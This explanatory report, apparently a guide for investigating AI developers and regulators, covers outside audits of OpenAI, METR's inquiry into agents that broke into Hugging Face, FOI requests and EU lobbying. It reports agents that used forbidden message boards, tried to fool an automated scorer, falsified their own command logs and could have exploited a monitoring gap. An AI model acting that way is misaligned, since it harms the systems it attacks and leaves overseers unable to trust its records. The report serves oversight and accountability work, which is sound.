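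No one has measured how many OpenAI employees stopped talking. The researchers also feared that the company would use the dismissals to pull back from outside scrutiny. In November, OpenAI agreed to a new six-week assessment, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is some evidence against a general retreat, but not about METR's future access.

An investigator who deals with a company's official contact should ask the company to confirm in writing what that person may share, and keep the confirmation. Confidential sources need separate channels, because a company that discovers a leak is likely to suspect first the employee whose job is to talk to outsiders.

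## Negotiating access inside a company

Investigators who rely on leaked files or public traces see only what a source could copy or an agent left behind. To get a complete set of records or test an unreleased model, they have to ask the developer. The developer can refuse, which gives it the stronger position in any negotiation over terms.

Developers have reasons to grant outsiders access. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, writes that outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and supply expertise the company lacks. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models for abilities such as hacking and deception. An assessor who works inside a company can also examine how it trains and monitors its models, which nobody can learn by prompting the finished product.

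### The terms of an inside audit

The *scope* is the set of questions the assessor may pursue. A company can grant generous access and still hide a serious problem by leaving it out of scope, or by limiting the assessment to a period that ends before the worst events. But the company has a legitimate reason to set some limit, since an assessor with no fixed question could occupy its engineers for months. A reasonable compromise is to agree on the main questions, let the assessor go beyond them if the evidence warrants it, and publish a list of what the company excluded.

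The contract also has to specify which systems and records the assessor can see. If the company picks the records, it can pick harmless ones, and even an honest search can miss the most important ones. The assessor therefore needs to know how the company selected the records and have a way to check for gaps.

The company's main worry is theft. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story republished by CNA, reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One precaution is to keep the material on the premises. METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system in July and August 2026. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the building. Brundage and colleagues also suggest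 showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, or having an AI system summarise it.

Records seldom explain why somebody made a decision, so the assessor needs to talk to employees too. Sydney Von Arx, who helped find OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, told NPR that employees show assessors their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If the company chooses the interviewees, it may leave out an engineer who raised an alarm. Even if she is interviewed, she may not mention it with her manager in the room.

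The company may reasonably fear that an assessor will publish one employee's mistake as fact. Some contracts therefore let the assessor publish information learned from employees only after the company confirms it in a formal statement, called an *attestation*. This catches errors, but it also lets the company suppress a true statement by declining to confirm it. The assessor should at least keep the right to report that the company declined.

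Companies may want to approve the assessor's staff as well. They can reasonably screen for security risks and links to competitors, but a company with an unrestricted veto could exclude its best-informed critics. The contract can list the permitted grounds for rejection and require the company to give its reason in writing.

Paid assessors have a reason to please the company, and Tech Policy Press points out that many are small organisations that could come to depend financially on the companies they assess. The company also has a legitimate reason to pay, because thorough work is expensive and an unpaid assessor may only be able to afford a superficial assessment. It is usually acceptable for the company to cover costs if the assessor discloses this and the amount doesn't depend on the result.

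A *redaction right* lets the company remove information from a report before publication. Companies need this to protect trade secrets and avoid revealing unfixed security flaws. But if the contract defines confidential information loosely, the company can remove the evidence for an embarrassing finding and leave the conclusion looking unsupported. Redactions are most harmful when the assessor can't mention them. After the monitoring test, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. CNA reports that the two assessors could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers can't judge how much is missing.

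The contract should also settle when the assessor can publish and who receives the unredacted report. A company needs time to correct errors and repair vulnerabilities, but without a deadline it can delay the report until people have lost interest. Sending the unredacted report to the company's board or a regulator helps because someone with authority over the managers can then compare it with the published version.

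All of these terms depend on who settles disputes about them. If the managers under examination make the final decisions on access and redactions, the assessor's other rights are worth little. A company may reasonably want to resolve a disagreement in private before the assessor complains in public. Transluce's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI lets it take a dispute from its contact at the company to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which it can also approach directly. The committee is meant to be independent of the managers, but it still belongs to the organisation under examination, so an outside arbitrator would be better.

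### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had announced it would work with METR on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. On 29 July, OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had publicly proposed the day before, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

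The agreement covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period set by OpenAI, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. The inquiry could therefore explain what the agents did, but not assess whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

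Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood describe their investigation in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI. After they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data and noted that the data was incomplete, the company invited them back twice in August, for two days each time.

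The researchers had much better data by the third visit. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its raw *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. Such a search can miss agents that helped with the preparations but never interacted with Hugging Face. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. In total, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

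To check for gaps, they took 100 random messages and searched their transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other assessors who depend on a company for records can use the same method if they have two sets of records that should match.

METR still had to rely heavily on OpenAI. Its researchers spoke to nine OpenAI employees in some depth and could request more data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. They also couldn't question the main model, an unreleased research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it even for its own researchers.

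#### Analysis by AI agents

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) long, so three people could not have read them all in six days. The researchers delegated most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. One agent missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

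GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice for analysing the transcripts, because about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on it. METR found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. The researchers didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. A second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have refused to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

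#### What the inquiry found

The firmest findings come from the message board's records. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had added a question about the test's role, and METR found that the test had contributed. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

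Some agents also tampered with their own records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised at least one action, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one it had run. The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but future assessors still can't assume that an agent's log is accurate, even if the company hands over all of it.

The finding about the agents' motives is less certain. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas The Decoder had reported that the goal was to steal test solutions. An outsider could hardly have discovered this, because much of the evidence was in the agents' chains of thought. But the motives overlapped. The researchers used AI to label 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, and it tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested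 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The conclusion therefore depends on which motive counts as the main one. The AI labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%, but the researchers had no time to check the labels in detail.

As Mother Jones remarked, METR's investigation was "not exactly a complete study". METR had itself called the investigation brief and spent several pages on its limits. It agreed to OpenAI's terms because otherwise it would probably have seen no transcripts.

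#### OpenAI's influence on the report

Under the agreement, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had over a hundred, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. METR states on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the report says so. This arrangement is much better than the one for the monitoring test at the same company in the same summer.

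OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They acknowledge in a footnote that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment for the inquiry, so this pressure came entirely from its wish to keep companies willing to cooperate.

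### The November agreements

On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally. OpenAI said the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the Trump administration, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

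In the table, Transluce's terms come from its own account, and the details of the other three agreements come from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, NPR's story and Mother Jones.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main restriction | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI approves which employees it can interview | Two reports, after redactions; OpenAI must attest to some findings from employees |
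| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Covers a single training run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI decides on any further access | One report, after redactions, with nothing on internal-only models |
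| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, which OpenAI has not defined | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Lessons and findings as the work progresses |

(Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the model gets a reward for success.)

Apollo's agreement has the clearest protections for readers. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions, and can say so if OpenAI declines to attest to something. However, Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can refuse to provide information on grounds of security, intellectual property or "technical infeasibility". A claim of technical infeasibility is hard for an outsider to challenge.

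METR's assessment covers only the chosen training run, but METR can set its own priorities within that run. It can also test saved versions of the model from different stages, which may reveal when an unwanted behavior first appeared. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a broader test of its monitoring, but the two sides have not settled the scope.

Transluce negotiated a useful right to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The agreement's weakest term covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one of these models but can't publish the results. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal one, so this restriction could hide from the public the sort of problem that led to these agreements. The Safety and Security Committee will get the full findings. OpenAI has good reason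 to keep unreleased products secret, but it could have asked Transluce to delay publication until release, at least for models it plans to sell.

Goodfire's work looks less like an audit. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of its independence. Its research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as a fourth independent check on the company.

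#### How the agreements compare with the promise

The agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the internal Slack messages in which employees discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, so the employee can't raise concerns with Apollo confidentially.

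Mowshowitz's more basic criticism is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

Employee-like access is a vague standard. Companies restrict what their own staff can see, and researchers at OpenAI lost access to the model behind the attack. In October, METR proposed a more precise standard, that assessors of unreleased models should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". Mother Jones reports that this would include training code and the company's simulation tools. An outsider could check a promise of such access by asking what OpenAI's own safety researchers can open.

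METR's proposal also called for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI admits in a footnote that the scope it agreed with METR is "less expansive". A study of one training run, even the largest, can't show whether the same problem occurs in other runs.

#### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 on the minimum conditions for an outside assessment. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, describes five parts:

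- The assessor gets enough access and resources for the job.
- It minimises and discloses conflicts of interest.
- It controls the methods, the analysis and the wording of its report.
- It publishes enough about its methods for readers to interpret the results.
- It protects sensitive information.

SecureBio sometimes takes money from developers to cover its costs, but the funding never depends on the results. It lets a developer identify confidential information before publication, but not conceal an unfavourable finding, and it tells readers whether redactions affected its conclusions. The terms that Apollo and Transluce announced seem compatible with these practices, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions. The terms of the earlier monitoring test were not compatible, because METR and Redwood couldn't disclose the redactions. Too little is known about Goodfire's terms to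 judge them.

An assessor with poor access can apparently still follow AEF-1 if it tells readers that the access was inadequate, as SecureBio does. The standard is therefore better at preventing misleading reports than at securing thorough ones. OpenAI could give every assessor terms that fit the standard and still break Altman's promise.

#### OpenAI's reply and Anthropic's pledge

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models".

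This is a fair defence of starting with a small pilot. Training records and unreleased models are valuable evidence, and few outsiders have seen them. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier. A better test will come in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks. OpenAI says this will include information on how test results inform its decisions to release a model.

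Anthropic promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access before OpenAI did, and had already taken part in METR's pilot assessment of agents inside AI companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Employee-level access would be a much bigger commitment. As with OpenAI, outsiders can judge whether Anthropic has honoured it by looking for named assessors and published terms on interviews, internal messages, redactions and unreleased models.

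### AVERI's assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues at AVERI and other institutions developed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are meant to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. This is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires the auditor to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more widely at risks across the organisation. The auditor might need to see how managers decided to release a model, as well as the model's test results. The paper proposes AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

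AAL-3 and AAL-4, which the paper judged out of reach for now, require still more access. To rule out serious deception, as AAL-4 requires, the auditor needs a way to discover things the company hasn't mentioned. For example, if the auditor had complete records of how a developer used its computers, a large block of computing that no disclosed project explained might point to a secret model. Brundage and colleagues list the allocation of computing power among the kinds of access an auditor may need, along with model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews.

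The November agreements are probably closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2, and together they don't amount to an audit of OpenAI. Assessors will see some material that outside testers rarely get, but each examines one part of the company's work and depends on the company for much of the evidence.

Audits also go out of date. The paper recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion expire automatically when an assumption no longer holds. In the monitoring test at OpenAI, METR and Redwood assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. By the time they published in October, OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards. CNA reports that METR and Redwood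 had not verified the patches, so readers can't tell from their review whether the current system is sound.

The paper's many co-authors include employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce. They have useful experience of what companies withhold, but their employers would also benefit if developers had to buy or host more audits.

### The Gujarat audit trial

The best experimental evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires certain polluting plants to have private environmental auditors. Each plant used to choose and pay its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Over two years they studied 473 plants, randomly assigning about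 half to the new system and leaving the rest under the old one.

Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant could no longer reward a favorable report or punish an unfavorable one. Engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

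Under the old system, many auditors reported that emissions were just below the legal limit. They recorded 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and became more truthful only at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest people.

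The plants responded by cutting emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest reduction compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk once the regulator could see accurate readings.

The researchers changed the assignment, the pay and the checking together, so the trial can't cleanly separate their effects. A reformer who copied only one of the changes might get a much smaller benefit.

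The trial is strong evidence that auditors can become unreliable when the companies they audit choose and pay them, and there is little reason to think AI companies and their auditors are immune. The remedy is harder to apply to AI. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's smoke and compare it with a legal limit, but no instrument can measure whether a model would deceive its developer. Gujarat also had enough qualified auditors to assign them at random, whereas only a few organisations can carry out an assessment like METR's. And the plants answered to a regulator that could punish them, while an embedded assessor usually has no power beyond publishing a report.

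Fees matter less in AI than in Gujarat, at least for nonprofits. METR and Transluce refuse payment from OpenAI for their assessments, but they need its permission to return, and paying them from a central fund would not change that. A closer equivalent would be a right to return for a fixed number of years, under a contract or law that the company couldn't cancel because of what they published.

The repeat measurements would be easier to copy. In the Hugging Face inquiry, for example, a second team could have relabelled a random sample of the transcripts that METR's AI agents had analysed. If the two sets of labels mostly matched, readers could have more confidence in the finding about motives. Brundage and colleagues want a permanent body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that inspects US accounting firms, with the power to revoke their accreditation. A developer could let a second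 team check a sample before that body exists.

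## Investigating the regulators and government testing institutes

Unlike Gujarat's pollution regulator, the overseers of frontier developers often can't punish a company, or have never used the powers they have. Advocacy groups have investigated public agencies, including the US Federal Trade Commission and the National Institutes of Health, for decades. These agencies are easier to get documents from than companies are, because most public bodies have a legal duty to answer requests for them.

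### What to look for in an overseer

| What to judge | An observable sign |
|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A law that lets it demand documents or a model, and a case in which it did |
| Staff and expertise | Technical posts filled, compared with the number of models it has to examine |
| Access to models | Days of testing before release, and whether the developer switched off safeguards for the test |
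| Independence from companies | Its funding, its leaders' previous and next jobs, and any published findings that a developer disliked |
| Openness | Published criteria, agreements and results, including a list of the models it tested |
| Action on complaints | How many complaints it received, investigated and closed, and how long each took |

These signs can mislead. The European Commission had no power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models until August 2026, so the lack of fines before then is not evidence that it was timid.

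Independence is the hardest quality to judge. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that the US testing institute CAISI is not independent of industry because it relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. These facts justify a closer look, but an office can be a contact point and still publish results that industry dislikes. Finding that CAISI had softened a draft report after a developer complained would be much stronger evidence.

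An overseer can also lack independence from politicians. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic.

### How many staff an overseer needs

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, including aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants and the approval of medical software. It splits each audit into three steps: designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials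 only judge the auditors.

Public bodies tended to do more when the information was sensitive, compliance was expensive to verify, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm, and in industries with only a few large companies. Frontier AI fits this description well, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need inside access. Private auditors under public supervision could handle most checks of governance and security, and tests that need only prompts.

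The researchers estimate that a large jurisdiction like the US or the EU might need hundreds of employees for this, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. The UK AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, would be at the low end of that range, though it has no rules to enforce. But they call the estimate a first approximation and concede that an industry's size doesn't necessarily predict how many audits it needs. They also recorded how the nine regimes work but didn't measure their effectiveness. The study can support a claim that an office of ten people is far too small, but it can't support the same claim about an office of 150.

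### Requesting documents

Anyone can request documents from a US federal agency or a UK public body. EU law gives the right to citizens and residents.

| | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply due | 20 working days, plus 10 in unusual circumstances | 20 working days, or longer to weigh the public interest | 15 working days, plus 15 in exceptional cases |
| Exemption for trade secrets | Exemption 4 | Sections 41 and 43 | Commercial interests |
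| Exemption for national security | Exemption 1 | Sections 23 and 24 | Public security |
| Exemption for deliberation | Exemption 5 | Sections 35 and 36 | Decision-making process |
| First appeal | To the agency, which must allow at least 90 days | Internal review, normally requested within 40 working days | "Confirmatory application" within 15 working days |
| Next appeal | Federal court | Information Commissioner, then a tribunal | EU General Court or European Ombudsman |

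The requester first has to work out who holds the document. Requests about the UK institute go to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, those about CAISI to the Commerce Department, and those about the EU AI Office to the European Commission. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) doesn't cover Congress or the president's closest advisers, but it may cover copies of their documents held by an agency.

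In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, asked the European Commission for the affiliations of the experts drafting technical standards for the AI Act, and for the agendas and minutes of one of their working groups. The Commission replied on 28 August, after the legal limit of 30 working days, that it did not hold the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly. Corporate Europe Observatory did not appeal. An appeal might have been worthwhile, since seven Commission officials were registered as observers on the experts' committee and might have kept their own notes.

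The next step is to ask for specific records from a fixed period. An official can quickly find "the agreement between CAISI and xAI, with any amendments", but a request for "everything about AI safety" is easy to delay. Requesting an index or a list of meetings first helps investigators choose the documents for a second request.

The researcher Mateus Carvalho published his full correspondence with the European Commission on AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents. In December 2025 he asked who had taken part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, what they had submitted and what the Commission's consultants had done. The Commission extended its deadline to 29 January 2026, missed it, and on 10 February proposed that he narrow his request to 15 documents. He objected that no EU law sets such a limit, but he ranked what he wanted and offered to accept only some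 of the nearly 1,000 feedback forms. The Commission later sent three replies with 17 attachments in total. His ranking was sensible because it let officials release the easy documents while they argued about the rest.

After a refusal, the requester should check whether each exemption cited applies to each document withheld. US, UK and EU officials generally have to release the parts of a document that no exemption covers. To withhold material under most exemptions, a US agency must also reasonably expect that disclosure would do harm. UK and EU officials must weigh the public interest before they withhold most commercial or deliberative material, but the EU allows no such balancing for public security. If the company has already published the information, the requester should include a copy in the appeal.

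Someone requesting records from a US agency can sue as soon as the agency misses its deadline, without appealing first. But suing usually requires a lawyer, and judges defer heavily to officials on classified material.

### Ombudsmen, registers and legislators

The European Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions. Complaints are free, but complainants must first contact the institution and must file within two years of learning the facts. The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads* notes that the Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding. Institutions usually accept them anyway. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* reports that they followed 89% of solutions proposed during inquiries and 78% of suggestions made at the end.

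Some of these successes may be small. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's failure to take a final decision* (2025) closed a case as settled because the Commission had replied, almost four months after the complaint, to a request for a translation of its AI guidelines. Other cases have achieved more. The Ombudsman inspected trade officials' documents on the AI Act after the Commission had failed to answer a nonprofit's request, and the Commission then agreed to release more of them. In another case (European Ombudsman, 2023), a nonprofit complained that a consultancy had a conflict of interest in a study on merger policy, and the Commission cancelled the contract during the inquiry.

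A complaint can also put pressure on an institution to answer a letter it has ignored. In June 2026 four groups wrote to the Commission about its new AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens. They had received no reply by 10 September, when the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to respond (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*).

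The UK's parliamentary ombudsman is less useful to watchdogs, because people have to complain through an MP about an injustice they suffered themselves. US federal departments have inspectors general rather than a general ombudsman. The inspectors general accept tips from anyone and decide for themselves which to pursue.

Lobbying registers and official calendars can show who had the chance to influence a decision. An investigator puts the drafts of a rule and officials' meetings with companies on one timeline, then looks for changes between drafts that match what a company asked for. The EU's register lists how much each organisation spends on lobbying, and senior Commission officials publish their meetings with lobbyists. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* puts the 2025 spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft on EU lobbying at more than €35 million. US lobbyists report every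 quarter how much they spent, what subjects they lobbied on and which agencies they contacted, but not which officials they met. The UK register covers only lobbyists for hire, so investigators also need the lists of ministers' meetings that departments publish.

Sometimes a register contains the lobbying document itself. Germany's parliamentary register includes *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which warned that the EU's draft code risked creating "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". Such a paper shows what a lobbyist wanted, but the investigator still has to find out whether anyone acted on it.

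Legislators can ask questions that officials find hard to ignore, and can help to involve public auditors, who can see internal records that a requester would never get. The US Government Accountability Office does much of its work at the request of Congress, while the UK's National Audit Office and the European Court of Auditors choose their own subjects but accept suggestions. A watchdog group is more likely to succeed with a narrow question, such as how many of CAISI's technical posts are vacant, than with a general plea to look into AI safety.

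### Who shaped Europe's code of practice

The EU's code of practice is a set of voluntary rules that help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft it, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part in the consultation. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published an investigation based on leaked lobbying papers and interviews with insiders.

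Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that model developers got dedicated workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the invitees. Civil-society groups mostly attended crowded meetings where they had to submit questions in advance, could not unmute and reacted to speakers with emojis. These groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials said only minor changes were still possible.

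The investigators also compared the lobbying papers with the drafts. Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list. The third draft made that change. The shared wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, since the drafters may have agreed with the argument or responded to wider political pressure to deregulate. The drafters' notes could help establish why they made the change.

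The groups also raised concerns about the consultants who supported the drafting. Wavestone had a deal to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model developers, and the think tank CEPS had the largest technology companies among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, but he wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them. Sources said the consultants summarised some of the written feedback, which could matter a great deal if the drafters read only the summaries.

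The Commission did not answer the investigators before they published. According to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), it then denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone involved could contribute on equal terms and by the same routes. The second claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend. A better defence would have been that developers know which tests are practical, and that a voluntary code is useless if none of them sign it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society.

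In June 2025 the two groups complained to the Ombudsman about the consultants' contract. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that they relied on a condition in the Commission's tender barring bidders with conflicting interests that could harm their work. The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a finding on the complaint.

The investigation does not seem to have reversed the change on discrimination. The final code requires developers to assess four specified risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, records that the code came out on 10 July 2025 and that the Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed it as adequate.

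Two later inquiries have put more pressure on the Commission. The first followed a complaint from a member of the European Parliament that the code seemed to excuse developers from some of the energy reporting that the AI Act requires. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026) dates the inquiry to 19 February 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, asked the Commission to justify its position that it could only approve or reject the code as a whole.

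The other inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory about the committee that drafts the AI Act's technical standards. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* put 13 questions to the Commission in September 2025 and demanded documents, including a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory had requested this information itself without success. The Commission supplied documents for inspection, some of which it had obtained from the standards bodies, but the Ombudsman can't show confidential material to the complainant. By April 2026, the Commission had clarified how it supervises the work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman still wanted to know whether the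 Commission could make the standards bodies more transparent, and asked for a meeting by mid-June.

### The White House's unpublished testing rules

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by 1 August but did not publish it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that could see the details.

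On 9 September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the White House to publish the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported the letter. Rocco, who announced it for the organisers, counted 28 signatories. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* lists among them Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute from the right, and Public Citizen and Free Press from the left. The groups could agree because the letter asked only for openness and took no position on how strict the reviews should be. Conservatives could also support its competition argument, that secret rules favour the large companies that have seen them over smaller and open-source developers.

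Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks for the framework's standards, requirements and structure, but concedes that officials may need to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. This concession contradicts The Next Web's view that the coalition had failed to engage with the security case for secrecy, which is that a published framework would show adversaries what the government checks.

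CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The public knows that GPT-6 Astra was reviewed only because Sam Altman said so. The White House did not respond to CBS News' repeated requests for comment, but according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*, a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy, saying that the government would not "broadcast" information to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

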